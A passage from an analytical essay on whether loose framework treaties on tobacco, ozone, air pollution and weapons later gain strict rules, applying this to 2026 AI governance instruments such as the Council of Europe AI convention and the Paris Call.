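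### The November 2025 conference

The members met again in Geneva in November 2025. An expert group had prepared a list of measures that go beyond the convention, such as banning tobacco sales to everyone born after a certain date. The conference's decision on the list, WHO FCTC (2025), "INVITES" members to note these measures, subject to their national laws and priorities. It also invites members to consider adopting them, according to ASH's *COP11 Synopsis* (2025), an account by a campaign group. On liability for the harm tobacco causes, members were again only invited to consider doing more, as the summary in PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* shows. (PAHO is WHO's regional office for the Americas.)

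The most disputed subject was new nicotine products. Brazil proposed a decision encouraging further measures to prevent nicotine addiction, and Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival text. The conference ran out of time and postponed the matter, according to Health Policy Watch's *Unprecedented levels of industry interference stalls regulations on new tobacco products*. The conference normally meets every two years, so its next session is due in 2027.

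The convention's 2003 wording contributes to this problem. It defines tobacco products as those made "entirely or partly" from tobacco leaf, which covers devices that heat tobacco. E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches contain no leaf, but manufacturers often extract their nicotine from it, so it is debatable whether the definition covers them. Article 5 includes a broader duty to adopt policies for reducing "nicotine addiction", which fits these products better but does not require any particular rule. The novel satellite in Canfil's experiment raised a similar problem.

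These products are already widespread. Of the countries that replied in 2025, 91 reported legal sales of nicotine e-cigarettes, but only 40 reported testing their contents.

### Stronger national laws

Tobacco rules have become stronger mostly through national law. In 2023 and 2024, at least 79 members passed or amended tobacco laws. More than a quarter of the countries that reported in 2025 said they had recently adopted measures that go beyond the convention. The Maldives, for example, has banned tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards. According to WHO (2025), 6.1 billion people now live under at least one of its recommended tobacco measures at the highest level, though only four countries have adopted the full set.

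National laws are easier to reverse than treaty limits. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 that would have banned sales to anyone born in 2009 or later and cut the number of shops selling tobacco by 90 per cent. A new government repealed those measures in 2024, before they took effect. The convention requires neither measure, so it did not prevent the repeal.

Whether the convention caused these laws is a separate question. In 2014 its members commissioned seven independent experts to study its first decade. The experts visited 12 countries, three from each of the World Bank's four income groups, and interviewed 350 people. They asked whether the country would have adopted each measure without the convention and, if so, whether it would have acted as quickly or as strongly. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* (Craig, Fong and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

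People in all 12 countries said the convention had speeded up tobacco laws. Iran had tried three times to introduce a comprehensive law before it ratified the convention in 2005, and succeeded the next year. Kenya, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka also passed their first national tobacco laws after joining. In Britain, work on smoke-free laws had begun before ratification, so the convention had more influence on later measures. British officials contrasted tobacco with alcohol, which has no such treaty, and said that pointing to an international commitment helped them win support across parties.

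These accounts are useful evidence of how the convention worked, but they probably overstate its average effect. The experts chose countries that already had some experience of tobacco policies, and each had to agree to take part, so the study was unlikely to include a country where the convention had changed nothing. Of the 350 people interviewed, 217 represented governments, and many may have wanted to credit a treaty they had worked on. A government's earlier decision to act on smoking can also lead to both ratification and a new law.

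### Did smoking fall faster?

Gravely and co-authors (2017) counted how many of five important tobacco control measures each of 126 countries had adopted at the highest level between 2007 and 2014, and compared this with the change in the country's smoking rate from 2005 to 2015. The average rate fell from 24.7 to 22.2 per cent. Each additional measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after they controlled for region, income and membership of the convention.

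On the lower estimate, the smoking rate in a country that adopted three more measures would be expected to fall by about 2.8 points more than in a similar country that adopted none. This difference is substantial, but the measures may not explain all of it. Governments find it easier to restrict smoking when fewer people smoke, so falling rates may also lead to stricter laws. The study also tested only the effect of the policies and did not test the effect of the treaty itself.

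Hoffman and co-authors (2019), writing in the *BMJ*, tested whether the treaty affected cigarette consumption. They collected figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which together accounted for more than 95 per cent of the world's consumption, and compared consumption after 2003 with what the earlier trend implied.

Suppose the average adult smoked 1,800 cigarettes in 2003, and the number had been falling by 20 a year. If that trend had continued, the average would have been 1,800 − 12 × 20 = 1,560 cigarettes in 2015. If the actual average that year was also 1,560, the estimated effect of the treaty is zero, even though smoking fell.

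Hoffman's team used two methods and found no significant change in the global trend in cigarette consumption, but the results differed greatly between regions. Adults in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than expected from the earlier trend, while those in low- and middle-income countries and in Asia smoked over 500 more.

This seriously challenges claims that the convention has transformed smoking worldwide, but the choice of 2003 is open to objection. The convention did not become binding until 2005, and the first members had until 2008 to meet the rules on pack warnings and until 2010 to meet those on advertising. The data therefore cover only a few years after the main duties fell due, so a gradual effect would be hard to detect.

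The method also assumes that the old trend would have continued. If rising incomes and new markets would otherwise have increased consumption in poorer countries, the convention could have prevented some smoking without visibly changing the trend. The global total also depends heavily on China and India, which have about half of the world's tobacco users. Craig and colleagues cite earlier research that found both countries lagging in carrying out the convention, partly because China's government owns its tobacco industry.

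The same uncertainty applies to the good results in rich countries, many of which had begun to restrict smoking long before 2003. The two studies are compatible. Strong policies may reduce smoking where governments adopt them, but the treaty has led too few of the largest tobacco-consuming countries to adopt them for the reduction to show in the world total. Comparing countries by the date each joined is a fairer test than using a single global date, although governments also choose when to join.

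## How often do loose first agreements become strict ones?

The ozone, climate and tobacco treaties are a poor sample because they are unusually famous, and agreements often become famous because they produced results. Suppose governments sign 100 loose agreements and 20 of them later gain strict rules. If half of those 20 become well known, but only 4 of the other 80 do, someone who knows only the famous agreements will see that 10 of the 14, or 71 per cent, gained strict rules, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

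Avoiding this mistake requires a list that includes little-known treaties. Two teams have used such lists to study environmental treaties. Neither measured exactly how often loose rules become strict, but both give reasons to doubt that they usually do.

### Most environmental treaties never change

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, followed 371 binding environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, governments had not formally updated 230 of them (62 per cent). They had added protocols to 85 and amended 75, and some agreements are in both groups.

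Only 23 per cent of the treaties gained a protocol. The share may be higher among treaties that governments meant as a first step, since many of the others were probably complete when signed. For example, three countries that agree on how to share a river may have nothing to add.

Laurens and colleagues then looked at which treaty features went with more frequent updates, and reported the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, a treaty with the feature is twice as likely to be updated as an otherwise similar treaty without it.

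| Feature | Any update | New protocol | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No original signatory has ratified, compared with all of them | 26 | 86 | 67 |
| More states joined later (per step on a logarithmic scale) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Members meet regularly | No clear effect | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| The text has a procedure for amendments or additions | 2.1 | No clear effect | 5.2 |
| Members vote more differently at the UN | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
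| The treaty restricts more kinds of activity | 1.2 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The figures in the first row are so large because they compare two extremes. A more realistic comparison is between two treaties whose ratification rates differ by ten percentage points. The ratio for any update is then 26 to the power of 0.1, or about 1.4, so the treaty with the lower rate is about 40 per cent more likely to be updated.

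Laurens and colleagues attribute this result to what governments learn from one another. A government that signs a treaty but does not ratify it shows that it is dissatisfied, and the others may change the terms to win it over. They might add funding, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for China and India, or weaken a duty, rather than make the treaty stricter.

New members can also make a loose treaty strict by changing what its majority wants. The whaling convention began in 1946 as a small group dominated by whaling nations. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and the members voted to set the catch limits for commercial whaling to zero.

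The study did not compare framework conventions directly with other treaties, so it can't show whether the framework form itself matters. In the full sample, though, shallow treaties were updated less often than deeper ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if governments mainly used updates to fill in shallow treaties. The measure of depth was rough, since it counted how many of eight kinds of activity, such as trade or construction, a treaty restricted and ignored how severe the restrictions were.

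A written procedure for adding rules had no clear effect on whether governments adopted protocols. Regular meetings had a clear effect only when the researchers separated protocols from amendments or removed the most extreme cases. Governments that already plan to add rules are more likely to schedule regular meetings, so the meetings may not be what leads them to adopt protocols.

The best support for the framework approach is that countries were considerably more likely to add protocols to a treaty if they disagreed more in UN votes when they signed it. One would expect this if governments that can't agree on details start with general aims and negotiate the rest later.

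All of these results are based on the number of updates, so a protocol that halves emissions counts the same as one that changes little. The 1979 Bonn Convention on migratory species had eleven updates, yet the International Regimes Database used it as an example of a very shallow regime, though some of the updates may have come after that judgement. The count also leaves out decisions that members take without changing the treaty. For example, members of a 1996 convention on sea turtles in the Americas have never amended it but have added to it through many resolutions.

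### Do ambitious goals change policy?

Loose agreements often contain an ambitious goal that no country is legally required to reach. In theory, the goal could lead to stricter policies by informing governments, shaming them or giving campaigners something to quote. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) tested this idea on 696 environmental agreements.

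The researchers looked for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding. They found 204 agreements with a specific and ambitious goal, but excluded 111 that also set binding targets for the same purpose, because they could not have isolated the effect of the goal. The remaining 93 agreements belonged to 18 groups of related treaties, which the researchers call regime complexes. They set aside the ten groups that dealt with small or local problems.

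For each of the remaining eight, they asked whether governments had adopted costly new policies after agreeing on the goal. If so, they used historical accounts to check whether the goal could have been a cause.

| Subject | What happened after governments set the goal | Could the goal have changed policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea fishing | Governments did little to enforce catch limits, and stocks fell | No |
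| Plant pests | The first international standards came only in 1993, and over 100 of 186 members had not begun required reporting by 2010 | Little or no effect |
| Haze in Southeast Asia | Indonesia did not ratify the 2002 agreement until 2014 | No |
| Desertification | Few costly policies followed, and desertification increased | No |
| Climate before the Paris Agreement | Governments failed to agree on how to divide up emissions | No |
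| Oil from ships | Policy changed, but for other reasons | No |
| Acid rain in Europe | Most governments had already decided to act | Marginally, in Britain |
| Ozone | Governments moved quickly to a phase-out | Possibly |

In 1973 governments set the goal of completely eliminating intentional pollution from ships, and oil tankers later became much cleaner. But most of the limits on oil discharges had developed before 1973. The rule requiring separate ballast tanks came after the United States threatened in 1977 to impose its own equipment standards on every tanker entering its ports, and its negotiators hardly mentioned the 1973 goal.

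In the two surviving cases, Benveniste and colleagues found that a goal might have helped by giving campaigners an argument to use against reluctant governments and by encouraging governments that were already keen. They found no good evidence that a goal had directly persuaded a reluctant government. Two out of eight is an upper limit, because the researchers neither ruled out nor proved an effect in those two cases.

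Even the ozone result provides little evidence about loose first agreements, because much of the evidence behind it concerns a goal in the preamble of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that already had binding limits. That goal was the eventual elimination of ozone-depleting substances. More than 120 countries repeated the treaty's words when they met in London in 1989 and broadly agreed on a ban as the "ultimate objective".

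Some of the other judgements are questionable. The researchers ruled out the early climate treaties, although several studies credit the Kyoto Protocol with cutting members' emissions by about 7 per cent. They also counted "combat desertification" as a specific goal, which is generous. And they tested only the goals, while a framework convention also sets up meetings, reporting and scientific assessments. Their results suggest that inspiring words achieve little by themselves, but these institutions could still matter.

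### The debate over gradual deepening

Bodansky and Diringer are more hopeful. They argue that strong international regimes usually develop gradually, because governments need time to agree that a problem exists, try out solutions and learn to trust an institution.

The European Court of Human Rights is an example of a loose agreement that became stricter. Governments adopted the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950 but took another eight years to set up the court. By 1970 it had issued only nine judgments. Governments could at first join the convention without accepting the court's authority, and they accepted it one by one as they came to trust the court. By 2010 the court was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year.

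World trade rules also became stricter. Under the original GATT system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, began with compulsory dispute settlement and a permanent appeals body. Rules on exporting dangerous chemicals and pesticides started as voluntary codes in the 1980s and became a binding treaty in 1998.

These cases show that many strong regimes began weak, but they don't establish that weak regimes usually become strong. Bodansky and Diringer acknowledge that regimes don't inevitably strengthen and sometimes weaken.

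The American political scientist George Downs, who had criticised Chayes and Chayes, also criticised this kind of optimism. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) described a school of thought he called "transformationalist", whose members believe that taking part in an agreement gradually changes what governments want. They therefore recommend including nearly every state, starting with soft duties, deciding almost unanimously and avoiding punishment.

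Downs objected that this design lets the most reluctant members set the pace. He asked what would have happened if France and Germany had begun European integration with a weak agreement that Britain found unthreatening, then waited for Britain to change its mind. He proposed starting with a small group that accepts strict rules and admitting other countries as they become willing to accept them. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) calls this "sequential construction" and argues that it reduces the usual trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments.

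Downs compared the two designs using fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Fourteen had all the features that transformationalists recommend. Seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement.

| | Wide and soft (14 agreements) | Small and enforced (7 agreements) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the median agreement | Lower | 53 per cent higher |
| Apparent failures | Nearly a third achieved nothing | – |
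| Growth in membership | – | 308 per cent on average |

The difference in depth remained after Downs controlled for the number of members. Growth of 308 per cent would take an agreement from ten members to about 41, so strict rules did not keep newcomers away from these seven agreements. But a small agreement can grow by a large percentage fairly easily, and one or two agreements can heavily affect an average of seven.

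The measure of depth is a bigger weakness. Downs estimated how much members' behaviour had changed since they signed, so his measure includes changes that would have happened without the agreement. Governments that accept enforcement may be the ones that already intend to act. Downs called the scale crude and urged readers to treat the data sceptically. Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom developed the criticism in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000).

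The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Bodansky and Diringer also recognise the advantages of starting with a small group of countries, and both sides use the European Union as an example. Downs accepted that his approach fails when a small group can achieve little without the countries that stay out. He thought a ban on landmines avoided this problem, because many of the countries that suffered from mines were willing to join. But a ban on anti-missile research would achieve little if only developing countries signed it.

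### European air pollution

Apart from the ozone treaties, Europe's air pollution treaties are probably the best example of loose commitments gradually becoming strict. Under the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, members "shall endeavour to limit" air pollution and gradually reduce it "as far as possible". According to Byrne's *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), heavily polluting states had refused to accept targets for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, so the negotiators settled for a loose text with provisions for research, monitoring and consultation.

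Sweden and other countries grew impatient and in 1984 formed the "30% Club", pledging to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The next year, the first sulphur protocol made the same cut binding on the countries that joined it. Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States did not join.

The convention therefore started with many members and loose obligations, but a smaller group wrote the first strict rule. This combines the approaches that Downs compared. The reluctant states stayed in the forum and its monitoring programme but could not stop the others from going ahead.

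This success was hard to repeat. In 1988 twelve countries declared that they would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 30 per cent, but only three had done so ten years later. Byrne suggests that campaign groups had pushed for this declaration, whereas governments had led the first.

The later protocols also became more sophisticated. A flat 30 per cent cut ignores the fact that some soils and lakes tolerate acid much better than others. Scientists therefore estimated the *critical load* of each area, the most pollution it could receive without significant harm. The second sulphur protocol, in 1994, aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between actual pollution and this level:

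*Required cut = 0.6 × (current pollution − critical load)*

Suppose a forest receives 100 units of acid a year and can tolerate 40. The gap is 60 units, so closing 60 per cent of it means cutting 36 units, which leaves 64, still more than the forest can tolerate. Governments chose this weaker target because of the cost, but it was based on actual harm and was far more exact than the 1979 wording.

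By 2015 the convention had 51 parties and eight protocols. The 1994 protocol also created a committee to review compliance. After its first review, the share of reports that countries submitted under the nitrogen protocol rose from 82 per cent in 1998 to 99 per cent in 2003. But about a third of the countries in the region had still not engaged with the protocols at all.

The European case is good evidence that loose wording can become strict, but much weaker evidence that this process cut emissions. Europe's emissions of acid-forming gases fell by 45 per cent between 1980 and 1994, but Byrne notes that some scholars attribute the first 30 per cent cut in sulphur mainly to industrial decline and changes in energy policy. Benveniste and colleagues say that most western European governments had committed to major cuts before negotiating any protocol. The convention may have contributed to Britain's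 change of course in the late 1980s, but North Sea gas and the growing popularity of the Green Party also made that change easier.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its members never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, including any invented later. But unlike a strict treaty, it has no inspectors and no routine way to check whether members are complying.

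The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995 and had a nearly complete draft by 2001.

In July of that year, the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections could expose commercial secrets and defence research but would not catch determined cheats, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed. Members set up a new working group in 2022, but the convention still has no verification system.

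Evidence of a serious breach was therefore not enough to produce stricter rules. Chemical weapons did come under stricter rules, but governments negotiated a separate treaty with inspectors from the start, rather than adding inspections to the loose Geneva Protocol of 1925. They finished the new treaty 68 years after the Protocol.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human decisions. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention with protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

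At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They agreed to continue talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a weaker text that leaves open whether future measures will be binding.

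Most governments taking part in the debate apparently wanted more. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Downs described this problem, in which a wide membership and decisions by consensus give the most reluctant states control.

The willing states could negotiate elsewhere. Governments dissatisfied with the same convention's rules on landmines adopted a complete ban in a separate treaty in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither ban. They would probably stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons too, and they are among the countries most able to build such weapons.

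### Pandemics

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Many of its duties are general, and governments left its central bargain to an annex. Under that bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating companies would make a share of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic. The agreement sets a target of 20 per cent for that share, at least half of it donated, but the annex must set out how the exchange works and what the companies' contracts contain.

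Governments planned to finish the annex by May 2026. It is still unfinished, and the agreement cannot open for signature without it. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

States could join the Vienna Convention on ozone while its first protocol was still under negotiation, whereas the Pandemic Agreement has to wait for its annex. The wait prevents governments from accepting the easy part and forgetting the rest, but it also lets a dispute about vaccines hold up everything else, including duties that nobody opposes.

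### How long did the first strict rule take?

The table counts the years from the first agreement to the next exact and binding rule. The tobacco convention already had an exact minimum size for pack warnings, so the table counts the years to its protocol on smuggling. The biological weapons ban was also binding from the start, but it lacks a rule on verification.

| Case | First agreement | Next strict rule | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
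|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Climate | 1992 | Kyoto Protocol | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| European air pollution | 1979 | First sulphur protocol | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | Protocol on smuggling | 9.5 | 15.3 |
| Biological weapons | 1972 | None | None after 54 years | – |
| Autonomous weapons | 2019 | None | None after 7 years | – |
| Pandemics | 2025 | None | None after 18 months | – |

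These seven cases are also well known and are not a random sample, so the four successes cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Ozone is the usual model for staged agreements, but each of the others took at least twice as long to reach its first strict rule. Ratification then added between one and seven years.

The four completed cases took about six years on average to reach adoption, but this average is misleading because it leaves out the unfinished cases. If governments adopted a verification protocol for biological weapons tomorrow, the average for the five completed cases would rise to almost sixteen years.

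## What do today's AI agreements bind anyone to do?

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the only treaty that sets general rules for AI systems, and as of December 2026 it is not in force. Most other international efforts on AI are declarations, meetings and promises with no legal force. Several governments have called for something stricter, but none of these calls has led to negotiations.

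### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. It opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. A preparatory study in 2020 gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join one, and rigid rules might hold back innovation.

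The text became looser during the negotiations. The first public draft, in 2022, sorted AI systems by risk and would have banned some outright. It also gave people specific rights, such as human review. Governments had dropped all of this by July 2023. They negotiated confidentially, so the record does not show who objected or why.

Article 16, on managing risk, is the closest the convention comes to a safety rule:

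| Article | Operative words | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1 | "shall" "adopt or maintain measures" to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Some measures, which may already exist |
| 16.2 | "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use | A judgement about when testing is appropriate |
| 16.4 | "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses | Considering a ban, but not adopting one |
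| 24 | "shall provide a report" within "the first two years" | A report by a fixed date |

Like the Paris Agreement, the convention is exact about procedure and vague about conduct. A government could review the use of AI in policing, decide that no ban was necessary and still comply fully with Article 16.4. The words "adopt or maintain" also allow a country that already has suitable laws to join without changing them.

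The convention's exemptions matter at least as much as its wording. National defence is outside its scope, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trained a dangerous model and used it internally for months, it would therefore be debatable whether the convention covered either activity.

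Members can either apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so the convention requires little new from the EU on this point.

### Why the convention is not in force

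The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first, by the EU, on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state. In late October, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed only that ratification among 21 signatories. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada have signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

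The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, even if four more signatories had ratified it the day after that record.

The Council of Europe's AI convention will also be hard to tighten. An amendment needs the approval of the Council's Committee of Ministers and then takes effect only once every party has accepted it. Suppose all 21 signatories join, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a given amendment within five years. The chance that all of them accept it in that time is 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent. Under the ozone and climate treaties, by contrast, an amendment can take effect among only the parties that accept it.

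The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so willing members could write a protocol. But the convention sets no date for one, and its conference of the parties can only consult and make recommendations. Members settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The strongest delegation of authority is domestic, since each member must have an independent body to oversee compliance.

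### No duty aimed at general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, can do many different tasks. Much of the current concern about AI safety is about the most capable of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules aimed at these models in twenty jurisdictions that do not host a leading developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It finds that the Council of Europe convention contains no such rules, so the eight jurisdictions that had negotiated or signed it gained no duty aimed at general-purpose models.

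The convention still covers such models, because it defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That plainly includes a chatbot. General wording may cover inventions that a list would miss, as in Canfil's satellite experiment. But the convention only requires parties to take measures regarding these systems, and it does not mention loss of control or help with building weapons of mass destruction, the two risks that Schwab and colleagues treated as specific to advanced models.

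National rules have a similar weakness. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected were in binding law. Five of the twenty binding laws and regulations in the sample defined general-purpose AI, compared with nearly half of the non-binding documents. Governments were therefore more precise in documents with less legal force, as members of the tobacco convention were when they put their detailed advice into guidelines.

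Compliance checks are also weak. Of 136 provisions on testing or verifying AI, six were in binding law, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Even 27 of the 39 absolute bans included no way of detecting a breach.

The rules also differ too much to be combined easily into a treaty. On loss of control, for example:

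- Ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- The Australian state of New South Wales sets limits on self-replication and asks for real-time "kill switches".
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice asks developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

No two of these share a threshold. Schwab and colleagues chose their sample deliberately and built their definitions partly on EU law, which favours the EU in the comparison. They also left out all military rules, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Their results are therefore more representative of the countries most likely to want a treaty than of those it would most need to restrain.

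### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a joint declaration at a meeting hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), commits them to "a structured framework for cooperation". The declaration is not a treaty, so breaking it has no legal consequences under international law.

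Its wording varies a great deal. The table uses the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Who | Words | Could an outsider spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers | Yes, if a country has no such channel |
| Developers | "Commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" | Partly: a missing report is visible, but a hidden risk is not |
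| Developers | "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" | Only with access to the company |
| Developers | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Hardly, since each developer judges what is appropriate |
| All signatories | "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" | No, because the words require no action |

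The voluntary pledge on shutdown mechanisms is the most interesting, because it applies "during training and internal use", a stage of development that the binding Council of Europe convention mostly exempts.

The signatories also commit to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, but this may require little. The declaration contains no standards or deadlines itself, so signatories have nothing to comply with in a country that has not established or recognised any standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration weak.

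The published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which reports a Canadian government announcement, lists six governments and ten companies. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI only on the Canadian one. The declaration is still open to new signatories, which may explain at least the additional governments.

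OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the discussion. The two most important governments therefore did not sign even though the wording was very loose. They may have objected for reasons unrelated to the wording, so this is weak evidence about what they would accept in another setting.

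### American and Chinese statements on human control

In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding, but it was fairly precise because it concerned a single decision.

Later US and Chinese statements are broader but less specific. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reports that Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement released after the talks included it.

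"Human control" has a wide penumbra, Hart's term for the borderline cases where it is unclear whether a word applies. Suppose an AI system picks forty targets and an officer approves the whole list in twenty seconds. One government could say that a human made the decision, and another that the officer merely confirmed the machine's choice. Without an agreed text, the two governments would also have to settle which words to interpret.

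Such statements still give officials a reason to keep talking and make it a little more embarrassing for either government to reject human control openly. But neither country could use them to show that the other had broken a promise.

### The UN dialogue and the Shanghai organisation

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion and imposes no duties. The UN General Assembly created it by consensus, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The next session is in New York in May 2027.

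The opening statements had little in common. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements contained very little about where governments could deal with risks to peace and security. The most promising common theme was access to AI technology. Access could matter for a future treaty because poorer countries may want it in return for accepting safety rules. The parties to the ozone treaty similarly won over China and India partly by paying the cost of compliance.

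The UN also has an independent scientific panel on AI, which can only advise. It released a preliminary report at the Geneva meeting. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes several initiatives that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced at the same meeting, including a global fund for AI and a pledge on child safety. The panel may matter more than the speeches, since shared scientific assessments helped governments compare proposals on CFCs.

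Ten days later, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The article, from a state newspaper, mentions no duty on members to test, limit or report on AI systems.

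An agreement that founds an international organisation normally binds its members on matters such as membership and funding, but these obligations do not themselves require members to make AI safer. The organisation could acquire influence over the rules later, as the International Monetary Fund's board did by interpreting a loosely worded founding agreement. This would depend largely on whether members gave it similar powers.

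### How the instruments score

The rough scores below use the three properties that Abbott and colleagues distinguished. They cover AI safety, not how each institution runs internally.

| Instrument | Typical words | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | "adopt or maintain measures" | None yet; high for members once in force | Low on conduct, high on reporting | Low: members consult and recommend |
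| Paris Call | "where appropriate" | Political only | Mostly low; medium for shutdown mechanisms | None |
| American and Chinese statements, 2026 | "always under human control" | Political only | Low | None |
| UN dialogue | "inclusive forum" | None | No rules to score | Low: a scientific panel advises |
| Shanghai organisation | "beneficial, safe and equitable direction" | No reported safety duty | Low | A permanent organisation, with no reported power to make safety rules |

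No instrument scores high on all three. The first ozone convention was also binding but vague, so a low score for precision does not rule out stricter rules later. But the Vienna conference that adopted it also instructed UNEP to resume negotiations on a protocol, with a target date of 1987. None of these AI instruments comes with a similar mandate to negotiate binding limits.

### Calls for something stricter

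Singapore made the clearest call for a framework convention. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should consider every option, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He asked governments only to explore the idea and offered no draft, although Garekar (2026) treats this as a proposal in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

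Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also suggested an international institution that could set technical standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as one example. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

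The same week, more than 20 countries, including Singapore, and the EU signed a non-binding declaration led by Finland and Norway. According to Garekar, it called for binding international oversight of frontier models (the most advanced ones) by governments, instead of self-regulation by companies.

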